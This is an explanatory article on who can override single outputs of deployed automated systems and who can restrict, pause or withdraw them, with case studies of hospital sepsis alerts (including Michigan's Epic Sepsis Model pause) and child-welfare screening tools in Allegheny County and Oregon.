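# Individual override and institutional control of deployed AI systems

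## Overriding one output and suspending the whole system

Hospitals, welfare agencies, airlines and banks use automated systems that score risks, recommend actions or carry them out. Frontline users, such as nurses, pilots and caseworkers, receive a system's outputs while doing their work. They can often override an output, which means rejecting, changing or ignoring it in the case at hand. Institutional authority is the power to restrict, pause or withdraw the system for all its users, and it is held by a committee, an executive, the supplier or a regulator. Laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly require "human oversight", which can refer to either power.

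### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one override in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. A few years ago he was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's electronic system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for intravenous fluids at once. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not keeping up, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

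This account is Hart's own, and the hospital would not comment on the case. *Incident 1374*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, qualifies nearly every detail with "reportedly" or "purportedly". Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed her.

Hart's refusal applied to one patient, and a physician still had to order the replacement treatment. Some hospitals require a physician's approval before a nurse can override an alert. In 2023, *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review relayed the account of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong about a patient with leukaemia. Under hospital rules, she had to follow the protocol unless a physician approved the override.

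Hart also could not prevent the next alert. The same flag could appear for another dialysis patient on another shift, and the same protocol would apply. Only the hospital could exempt dialysis patients from the protocol, raise the threshold for an alert or switch the tool off.

UC Davis Health made such a decision about a different device. In 2023 it began piloting BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe, who also represents the nurses' union there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that she often followed up on them without finding a problem. She could judge each alert but could not end the pilot. The institution ended it after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Beebe said nurses were noticing the sickest patients much faster than the device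 was.

### Six actions in order of reach

Who can take which action depends partly on whether an organisation is the AI system's provider or its deployer. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, sets out how European Union (EU) law defines these roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital, agency or bank, uses the system under its own authority. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that an organisation which outsources development may or may not count as a provider, depending on how much control it keeps. Some American hospitals, including Stanford Health Care and Mount Sinai, now build tools in-house and so fill both roles. A deployer can switch a system off only at its own sites, so suspending it at every site requires action by the provider or by a regulator with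 power over the provider.

| Action | Who normally holds it | What the holder can see | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Override:** rejecting, changing or ignoring one output | The frontline user, sometimes with a superior's approval | The person or case at hand, and a handful of other outputs | The benefit of that output, if it was right |
| **Stopping one run:** halting a task that the system has begun | The frontline user or operator | The run in progress | The unfinished work, and the time to put right a half-completed task |
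| **Restriction:** keeping the system running for fewer users, sites, patients or purposes, or with tighter limits | A committee or senior professional at the deployer; the provider; a regulator | Results by site, purpose or type of patient | Correct outputs for the excluded group |
| **Pause:** switching the system off for all users for a time, with return possible | An executive or senior lead at the deployer; the provider; a regulator | Pooled results, complaints and incident reports | Every correct output until the system returns |
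| **Withdrawal:** ending use or supply for good | The deployer for its own use; the provider for supply; a regulator | The record of a whole trial or period of use, and the alternatives | Future benefit, and the money and training already spent |
| **Recall:** correcting or removing a product already in users' hands | The provider, voluntarily or on a regulator's order | Reports from many deployers, with little detail on any one case | Service at many sites, including those where the product worked well |

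Legal texts often call a pause a "suspension", and an organisation's decision to end its own use of a system is also called decommissioning. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act gives "withdrawal" and "recall" narrower meanings than they have in ordinary use. Withdrawal means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. "Withdrawal" is used here in its ordinary sense, which includes a hospital giving up a tool for good, although the Act's definition does not cover that case.

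*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these steps in a radiology department. A radiologist spots a wrong AI output and changes the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer, who works from summary dashboards, reviews the pattern of false positives and false negatives. A governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups. The clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor, which must know about a fault before it can recall the product. In the table's terms, this suspension is a restriction if the tool keeps running for other conditions.

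Every action in the table has a downside when the system was right. An American Medical Association article describes a study of TREWS, a sepsis-detection tool. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, the median time to a first antibiotic order was nearly two hours shorter than in the comparison patients, after adjustment for patients' presentation and severity of illness. Clinicians may confirm the clearest cases fastest, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. But a nurse who dismisses a correct alert puts some of that gain at risk for one patient, and a hospital that pauses a reliable tool does so for all its patients.

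Leaving a poor system running also has a price, and frontline users pay much of it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimated for Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulls them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Mitchell can conclude that any particular alert is false. He cannot remove the duty to check the next one. (Kaiser says that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and that decisions stay with care teams.)

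A formal power to override can also be hard to use. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the authority to change a job seeker's category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

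Even a user who has the time and permission to override a wrong output may accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated outputs without enough checking. The EDPS attributes this bias to trust in the system's apparent expertise, which is strongest where the data are specialised and the user feels unqualified to object. It argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. Experiments have measured this bias among radiologists and other professionals.

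### What one user sees and what the pooled count shows

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tool produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. Staff catch and override 60% of these errors, or 30 a day, and miss the other 20. Then the mix of patients changes and the error rate rises to 15%. Staff still catch 60%, so they now override 90 errors a day and miss 60. To bring the missed errors back down to 20, they would have to catch 130 out of 150, or 87%.

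One nurse can hardly detect the change. Suppose she sees five outputs a day and recognises every error, which is a generous assumption. If errors occur independently, the chance that all five outputs are right is 0.95⁵, or 77%, before the change and 0.85⁵, or 44%, after it. Even after the change, zero is still the most common number of errors in a day. If she catches only 60% of errors, like her colleagues, the chance that she notices none in a day is 86% before and 62% after. She could eventually detect the change by keeping a tally, since 25 outputs should contain between one and two errors at the old rate and nearly four at the new one. But few nurses keep such a tally, and a high count in one week could still be due to chance.

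The pooled count removes that doubt. At the old rate, the daily number of errors averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so it falls between 30 and 70 on nearly all days. A count of 150 is more than 14 standard deviations above the average, so a single day's figures would justify asking what had changed.

To produce that count, however, the hospital needs a way to find errors. It can have experts check a sample of outputs, or it can count overrides, which many organisations treat as a warning sign. Counting overrides requires software that records them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that a clinical system log whether the clinician accepts, modifies or rejects each output, along with what the clinician did instead, and that developers build this in before the system is used with patients. The proposed purpose of the data is to train the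 AI on clinicians' preferences, but the same log would supply the daily total.

Automation bias can make this method fail. If staff grow complacent and catch only 20% of the 150 errors, they override 30 a day, the same number as when the tool was working well. The override count therefore doesn't reflect the rise in uncaught errors from 20 to 120 a day, which an independent check of the outputs would reveal.

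A pause on the bad days would prevent all 60 uncaught errors, but the hospital would also lose 850 correct outputs a day. The pooled count shows that something is wrong, but not whether a pause would leave patients better off, because that depends on how well staff manage without the tool.

It also cannot show that one patient is an exception. Suppose that five of the day's 1,000 outputs concern people on dialysis and that the tool is wrong about all five. At the old error rate, that would raise the daily total of errors from 50 to about 55, which is well within ordinary variation, and the tool would still appear about 95% accurate. A nurse with one of those five patients might see the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers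 questions. Statistics drawn from the same electronic records also lack this information.

Checking a sample of outputs only partly closes this gap. The EDPS warns that such reviews come after decisions have taken effect, that people outside the sample get no check, and that a system's failures with a small group can go unnoticed. A hospital could find the problem by breaking its results down by kidney function, but somebody must first suspect that kidney function matters. In this example, the nurse at the bedside suspects it first, but a committee must decide on the remedy, a restriction that exempts dialysis patients. The committee has no reason to look for the problem if the nurse's override leaves no record.

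### Oversight, control and the "loop"

Researchers have tried to clarify these terms, but they have mostly classified them by something other than reach. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight. Control happens before or during operation and uses technical or managerial means to try to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives to avoid them. The paper draws on research about company boards, which treats control as the capacity to start, constrain or end an action and oversight as watching what others do.

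On these definitions, an override made before an output takes effect is control, while a board that reads a year of results and ends a contract is exercising oversight. A pause is harder to classify because the decision comes from governance and usually follows a review, yet its purpose is to prevent the next failure. Manheim and Homewood partly allow for this by saying that preventive oversight requires some form of control. But they also list shutdown procedures alongside human approval of decisions as forms of human control, which puts a step that can affect every user in the same category as one that affects a single case.

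Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector who rejects faulty products at the end of an automated factory line. Managers can draw the system's boundary around the line alone, with the inspector as its overseer, or around both, with the inspector as a human inside the system. Manheim and Homewood regard this as a real management choice that affects how the firm runs the line. Neither description determines whether the inspector may stop the line.

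Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the human's role differently, by what would happen if the human did nothing. If no output could follow, the human is "in the loop" and works as a gate, as when a computer acts only after a person approves. If the system would produce its output anyway, but the human could prevent or change it, the human is "on the loop" and works as a switch, as when a computer gives a person a few seconds to veto. A compulsory sign-off remains a gate even when the person signs without reading, which is why Baum and Laux deny that being in the loop amounts to oversight.

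*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes an AI system that takes the patient's history but may not offer a diagnosis or treatment plan. A physician reviews each case, then either edits and authorises the proposed advice or contacts the patient directly. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, calls for review on request, so that a patient or clinician can have a professional check an output before anyone acts on it. Both safeguards work on one output at a time, so a physician who withholds approval protects her own patient but leaves the system running for other patients.

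Baum and Laux come closer to the difference in reach when they divide supervision by timing. Someone who watches in real time can change the current decision, while someone who reviews logs every week can change only later ones, for instance by adjusting settings or calling for retraining. Someone who sets limits in advance shapes what the system may do at all. Yet their formal definition of a human on the loop covers anyone who can override an output "or P itself", where P is the whole decision process, so it includes both a nurse who cancels one alert and an executive who switches off all the alerts.

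"Human in command" is the label closest to institutional authority. It comes from guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces. The guidelines define it as the capability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use the system. They define "on the loop" as intervention during the design cycle combined with monitoring, so that phrase can describe an engineer as well as a bedside nurse. cep's policy brief on the guidelines, *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, lists both the ability to override AI decisions and the decision not to use AI as examples of the same requirement.

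Gaube and colleagues come closest to separating the powers by how much of the system each one affects. In their real-time layer, people correct single outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for trends across many cases and change the system or the work around it. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. One person can fill more than one of these roles. For example, a radiologist who overrides an output may also report a pattern across cases to the people who can act on it.

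Job descriptions can still fail to distinguish these powers. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and can override its triage priorities, adjust its alarm thresholds or escalate a problem to the provider. Overriding a priority affects one patient, but changing a threshold may affect every patient on the unit, including colleagues' patients. Baum and Laux place all three actions in the same corrective role, so the hospital still has to decide which ones the clinician may take alone.

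## Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan, April 2020

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an automated sepsis alert after nurses reported that it was going off too often. The alert came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health record software to many American hospitals.

### How the model produced an alert

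*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Epic's sepsis model as a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in a patient's record a fixed weight and turns the total into a risk score. Epic built it on data from three health care organisations, not including Michigan. The model scored each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

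Karandeep Singh, who heads the University of Michigan's Clinical Intelligence Committee, said in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis within the next six hours. On that reading, a patient who just reaches the threshold has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time, so a threshold this low produces many false alarms even when the model works as intended.

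The alerts went to clinicians, including nurses, so they could watch high-risk patients more closely. The papers on the Michigan decision do not describe what a nurse had to click to dismiss one, but alerts at other hospitals give some idea. At Henry Ford Health, another Michigan hospital system, an emergency department alert keeps appearing until the nurse orders tests or selects a reason such as "Already Done" or "No Suspicion of Sepsis" (Henry Ford Health, 2023). Houston Methodist's *“Snooze” Button Added for Sepsis BestPractice Advisory (BPA)* announced a button that silences an alert for 15 minutes so the nurse can reassess the patient before it returns. The University of Michigan's Mott Children's Hospital used a separate paediatric alert. According to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, that alert continued unless the nurse completed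 a second screening form exactly as the software required.

### The nurses' reports and the committee's decision

After the first COVID-19 patients arrived, nurses at Michigan reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that, in Singh's words, "felt untenable". The university stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021).

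Their paper says that the university "paused" the alerts. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) write that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee decided to "decommission" the model because of "spurious alerting". Singh is an author of both papers, and the letter notes that one of its authors chairs the committee, so the difference between "paused" and "decommission" is probably one of wording.

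Later evidence supports describing the alerts as "paused". Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that Michigan was using the original model for live alerts before it changed to version 2. Their Michigan data start on 11 November 2024, immediately after that change, so the original alerts must have resumed between April 2020 and then. They may have resumed much earlier, because Singh described the alert threshold in the present tense when the university publicised the 24-hospital study, published in November 2021. None of these papers reports when the alerts resumed, who approved their return, or what conditions the model had to meet.

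The hospital also seems to have kept the model running while the alerts were off, since Kamran and colleagues had scores for adult hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020, which includes the months after the decision. If the software was still producing scores during those months, the committee could have studied them before turning the alerts back on, though no paper reports that it did.

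### Counting alerts at 24 hospitals

Wong, Cao and colleagues checked whether the nurses' reports matched the number of alerts. They collected scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems: the University of Michigan, NYU Langone Health in New York, Mass General Brigham in Boston and BJC HealthCare in St Louis. They aligned the scores to the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, up to one per patient per day.

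| Week beginning | Inpatients | Alerts per day | Share of inpatients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of inpatients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan stopped its alerts around the end of this period.

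Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer patients at low risk. That explains some of the rise in the share, but not the rise in total alerts. If none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would have triggered an alert, the total would have stayed at 953, and the share among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have had another cause, such as sicker patients or changes in what staff recorded and ordered.

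These figures support the nurses' claim that alerts had increased, but they do not show that the additional alerts were wrong. Wong and colleagues did not check which patients had sepsis, and they note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Many alerts may therefore have been for patients who were deteriorating. The researchers add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infection, so these may not suit patients with COVID-19.

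The researchers estimated daily alerts by applying one threshold and one daily limit to every hospital's scores, rather than counting the alerts nurses saw on their screens. By this estimate, the average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to about 57. Repeat alerts for the same patient would have added to the real burden. Singh also said the study did not measure alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when they receive too many alerts.

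The paper reports a pause only at Michigan, and does not report whether the other three systems changed their alerts, left them on or were showing them to staff at all. Singh said that higher sepsis scores seemed to be common at hospitals around the country, but that doesn't show how those hospitals responded. If they did nothing, that would help show whether Michigan's committee was unusual.

### Fever, COVID-19 and dataset shift

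Finlayson and colleagues attribute the Michigan problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it later receives. They argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, fever in a hospital patient was a fairly useful sign of bacterial infection. During the pandemic, wards filled with patients whose fevers came from COVID-19, a viral illness, but the model's formula stayed the same.

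Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital has 100 patients with fever and 20 of them develop bacterial sepsis. Then 100 patients with COVID-19 and fever arrive, and 4 of them develop it. The rate among all feverish patients falls from 20% to 12%, or 24 in 200. A model built on the earlier patients would still treat fever as a sign of a 20% risk. It would send more alerts, and a larger proportion of them would be false.

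This explanation is plausible, but the letter gives no accuracy data to support the word "spurious". Some evidence also suggests that the model did not become worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of nine hospitals which found that the model did this about equally well whether or not patients had COVID-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* says the study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022.

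These findings can both be true. A model may rank patients in much the same order as before but give them all higher scores, so a fixed threshold of 6 flags many more of them. If that happened at Michigan, raising the threshold would have restricted the model to fewer alerts without switching them off. A threshold of 8 was still within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases of sepsis, and neither 2021 paper reports whether the committee considered raising it.

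### Why nurses could not fix the problem by dismissing alerts

A nurse has to assess the patient before she can responsibly dismiss an alert, so a dismissal can prevent unnecessary treatment but saves her little time. Like Hart's refusal in Nevada, a dismissal also does not prevent the next alert.

Staff could instead dismiss alerts without looking. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, even before the pandemic a patient who triggered an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the hospital stay. A nurse who ignored every alert would have been right for about seven in eight of these patients, but the others might have needed urgent treatment.

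The committee could stop all the alerts at once and compare reports from different wards. The hospital had the scores for every inpatient and could count them, but the published accounts attribute the decision to the nurses' reports and mention no count made at the time. The committee seems to have acted on those reports without waiting for proof that accuracy had fallen. The 24-hospital analysis appeared 19 months later. The hospital made the decision itself and did not need an order from Epic or the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates some clinical software as medical devices.

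I think this was a reasonable way to decide.

A hospital can reverse a pause in alerts, but during a surge it may not have time to measure their accuracy, because that requires establishing which patients really had sepsis.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that clinicians flag a model when its predictions stop matching their own judgement or when their patient population changes, and that the committee make reporting easy, tell clinicians what became of their reports and monitor the model's performance. Some causes of dataset shift are easier for the committee to see, and others are easier for clinicians. A software update can silently change the definition of a variable in every patient's record, which a committee can detect by comparing the model's inputs before and after. A clinician is more likely to notice that a ward has started using a new documentation template. For unexpected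 events such as a new disease, Finlayson and colleagues list temporary deactivation and retraining as possible remedies, depending on the cause.

### What patients might have lost

Switching off the alerts could have delayed treatment for patients whose sepsis the model would have caught and staff would have missed. The best evidence on how often that happened comes from before the pandemic. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), according to a summary by NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

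HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* reports that the model identified 7% of sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the most important figure for considering a pause. Epic described the same result more favourably in a statement to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That is about four patients a week over the ten and a half months of the study.

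Four a week is a rough and probably high estimate of the possible loss, because an alert helps only if someone responds to it and treatment then starts sooner. Patient numbers and the pattern of illness were also different in April 2020.

Kamran and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that the loss was large. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and measured the model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they stopped counting once a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had ordered tests or treatment for sepsis. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly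 detecting that a clinician already suspected an infection.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, an Epic spokesperson cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. No published study compares outcomes at Michigan with the alerts on and off, so the effect of this pause on patients remains unknown.

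### Version 2 and the work it leaves to each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues covers 227,091 encounters at Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four sites, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. It also performed reasonably well against clinicians' own recognition of sepsis, with an AUC of at least 0.80 at every site.

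False alerts remain common. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, only 13% of the patients it flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 20% to 26% at the other sites. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would develop within 12 hours, with Michigan at the upper end of that range. The analysis also excluded about 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients because they met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model cannot predict reliably.

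The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The researchers therefore ask each hospital to test the model on its own patients, silence repeat alerts, and plan how staff will sort true alerts from false ones, for instance by having a bedside nurse screen them. They did not measure whether version 2 reduces deaths. All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results may not apply to a hospital that installs it unchanged.

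Silencing alerts also has risks. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an unadjusted version 2 of the model on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston. The model ran in the background without showing clinicians its scores. Judged by each patient's highest score, it had an AUC of 0.86 and produced about six false alerts for every true one. When each prediction was evaluated separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUC was 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

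When the researchers simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress a later one closer to the onset of sepsis. A muting rule applies to every patient in the hospital, and nurses cannot assess the alerts it mutes. A hospital that adopts such a rule would need to check which alerts it mutes, as well as how many.

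## Whether frontline users catch faulty outputs

Nurses at Michigan could tell something had changed because the sepsis alerts multiplied. Users get no such warning when wrong scores arrive at the usual rate. Some of the best field evidence on whether users catch these errors comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a call worker records the details, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Since August 2016, staff have also had a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

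The first version of the tool used more than 100 facts about each child and the adults involved, including earlier child welfare cases, jail bookings and public benefits. One model estimated the chance that the child would be placed outside the home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. Each estimate became a number from 1 to 20, and the call worker saw only the highest number for any child in the report (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*).

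A placement score of 18 or more produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, which meant that the county should investigate. Supervisors could override the flag despite its name, and the county documented and reviewed those overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues write that the call worker decides and needs a supervisor's approval only to close a flagged report, but the county says that supervisors make every decision after hearing the call worker's recommendation. The "workers' decisions" in the research may therefore be joint decisions by call workers and supervisors.

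Staff often used their freedom to override the system. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they investigated 61% of flagged reports and 31% of reports with low scores.

### A fault that mostly lowered the scores

The county itself found the fault some time after launch. Live database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. In its 2019 document, the county describes a problem that could have had this effect, but does not say it was the fault in the study. Programmers had pointed some queries at the tables for finished records when the data for a new call were still in temporary tables.

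De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the county had fixed the fault by the time they published, but they do not say when it was discovered or fixed, so its exact duration is unknown. Wrong scores appear in the data they studied from August 2016 to December 2017, a period of 17 months.

The same researchers reanalysed the case two years later in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They measured how common wrong scores were by comparing the score staff saw in each of 10,946 reports with the score the model should have produced.

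| Score shown to staff | Reports | Flag missing | Flag shown wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 1,682 | 1 |
| Correct | 2,458 | 223 | 7 |
| Too high | 2,652 | 53 | 33 |
| All reports | 10,946 | 1,958 | 41 |

Only 22% of reports had exactly the right score. Most errors were small, and some had a legitimate cause, such as a change of suspected perpetrator after the call. But 69% of the 2,849 reports that should have carried a flag did not. A flag could be wrong even when the score was right, because it depended on the placement score alone.

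### How staff responded to the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions in the 19 months before launch with decisions in the 17 months after it. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate, such as those of sexual abuse or bodily injury, and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports for which staff had a score and could choose whether to investigate.

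The clearest result concerns reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and about 30% of the rest. The distinction seems justified, because more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. Investigators could not see the scores, so the scores cannot have directly influenced who received services.

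Staff also investigated a similar share of the reports that should have carried a flag regardless of the score displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on wrongly flagged reports is much weaker. Staff investigated 57% of these, compared with 66% of all flagged reports, which suggests that they recognised some of the errors. But the 2022 analysis contains only 41 such reports, so the 57% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Fogliato and colleagues also found a hint of automation bias. Staff appeared to investigate wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Both findings could be true if wrong flags raised the investigation rate, but by less than correct flags did.

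Families with underestimated scores were also at higher risk than their correct scores alone implied, so staff may have had unusually strong reasons to investigate them. Nobody knows how many more of these families staff would have investigated if they had seen the correct scores, or what happened to the children in the underestimated reports that staff closed. The study supports the claim that human judgement limited the damage, but it cannot show that no damage occurred.

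### Why the overrides did not expose the fault

Staff could make a good decision without knowing that a score was wrong. For example, they could hear an alarming account by phone, see the family's true history in the database and investigate despite a score of 12. But that decision would not correct the faulty queries, which would still be used to score the next family.

The county also kept little record of these decisions. It logged overrides of the mandatory flag, but the fault mainly produced low scores and missing flags. Under the first version, staff needed no approval to investigate a low-scoring report, so the override log would have missed the most common way they corrected the error. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes a second version that partly fixes this. It recommends closing a report if the score is below 11 and every child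 is at least 12, and staff must override that recommendation to investigate. The rule covers only about 4% of reports.

In a survey for the county's process evaluation, nearly three-quarters of call workers said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. Some told a supervisor or contacted technology staff, while others checked the data themselves. The county later added a way to report surprising scores through the tool. It has not said whether such reports led it to the fault, but it concedes that its initial quality checks were insufficient.

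Another episode shows how easily information could fail to reach the county's leaders. In late 2017 the hotline was short of staff and calls were increasing, so workers began sorting reports by apparent seriousness before running the score. A week or two later, the tool rated some reports in the "likely not serious" pile as high risk. Frontline managers did not report the problem, and the county wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". Staff had in effect set the tool aside for a whole group of families, although no one with institutional authority had decided to do so.

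The published accounts mention no pause while the county dealt with the faulty queries. The first version ran until November 2018, when the second replaced it. The county had a reasonable case for leaving it on, since most scores were close to correct and staff investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports after launch, up from 58% before. It also had a case for a pause, since staff had screened calls without a score until 2016 and could have gone back to that method. The researchers' reassuring results appeared only in 2020, too late for the county to use in deciding.

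Some overrides may themselves be errors. The county argues that staff too often close high-scoring reports about older children because the allegations don't sound like abuse, although hospital records show that these children face a higher risk of serious injury. In 2019 the county was considering stronger measures to bring staff decisions closer to the scores.

### Oregon ends its use of a similar tool

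In 2018, Oregon's Department of Human Services introduced a hotline tool that used Allegheny County's basic procedure and added a statistical correction for historical bias. Oregon's hotline workers had much the same power as Allegheny County's to use their own judgement about which reports to investigate.

The agency's leaders then ended the tool's use for everyone. On 19 May 2022, deputy director Lacey Andresen told staff by email that they would stop using it at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that she cited "extensive analysis" and the aim of reducing disparities in which families the agency investigates. Her email came weeks after their news agency, the Associated Press, covered Carnegie Mellon University research which found that the Allegheny tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children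 in its early years.

A spokesman, Jake Sunderland, gave a more technical reason in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022). He said the agency had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process with Structured Decision Making, a less automated method that uses information about the particular family. Staff could not incorporate the risk score into that method. He denied that the decision was connected to the press coverage. Ron Wyden, a US senator for Oregon who had asked the agency about racial bias, welcomed the decision as a response to his concerns.

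These explanations are compatible, since an agency can adopt a new process partly for fairness and then drop a score that doesn't fit it. But the timing alone cannot show how much the coverage or the senator mattered, and Sunderland declined to tell the Associated Press about any disparities behind the change. No account mentions a calculation fault or a pattern of overrides.

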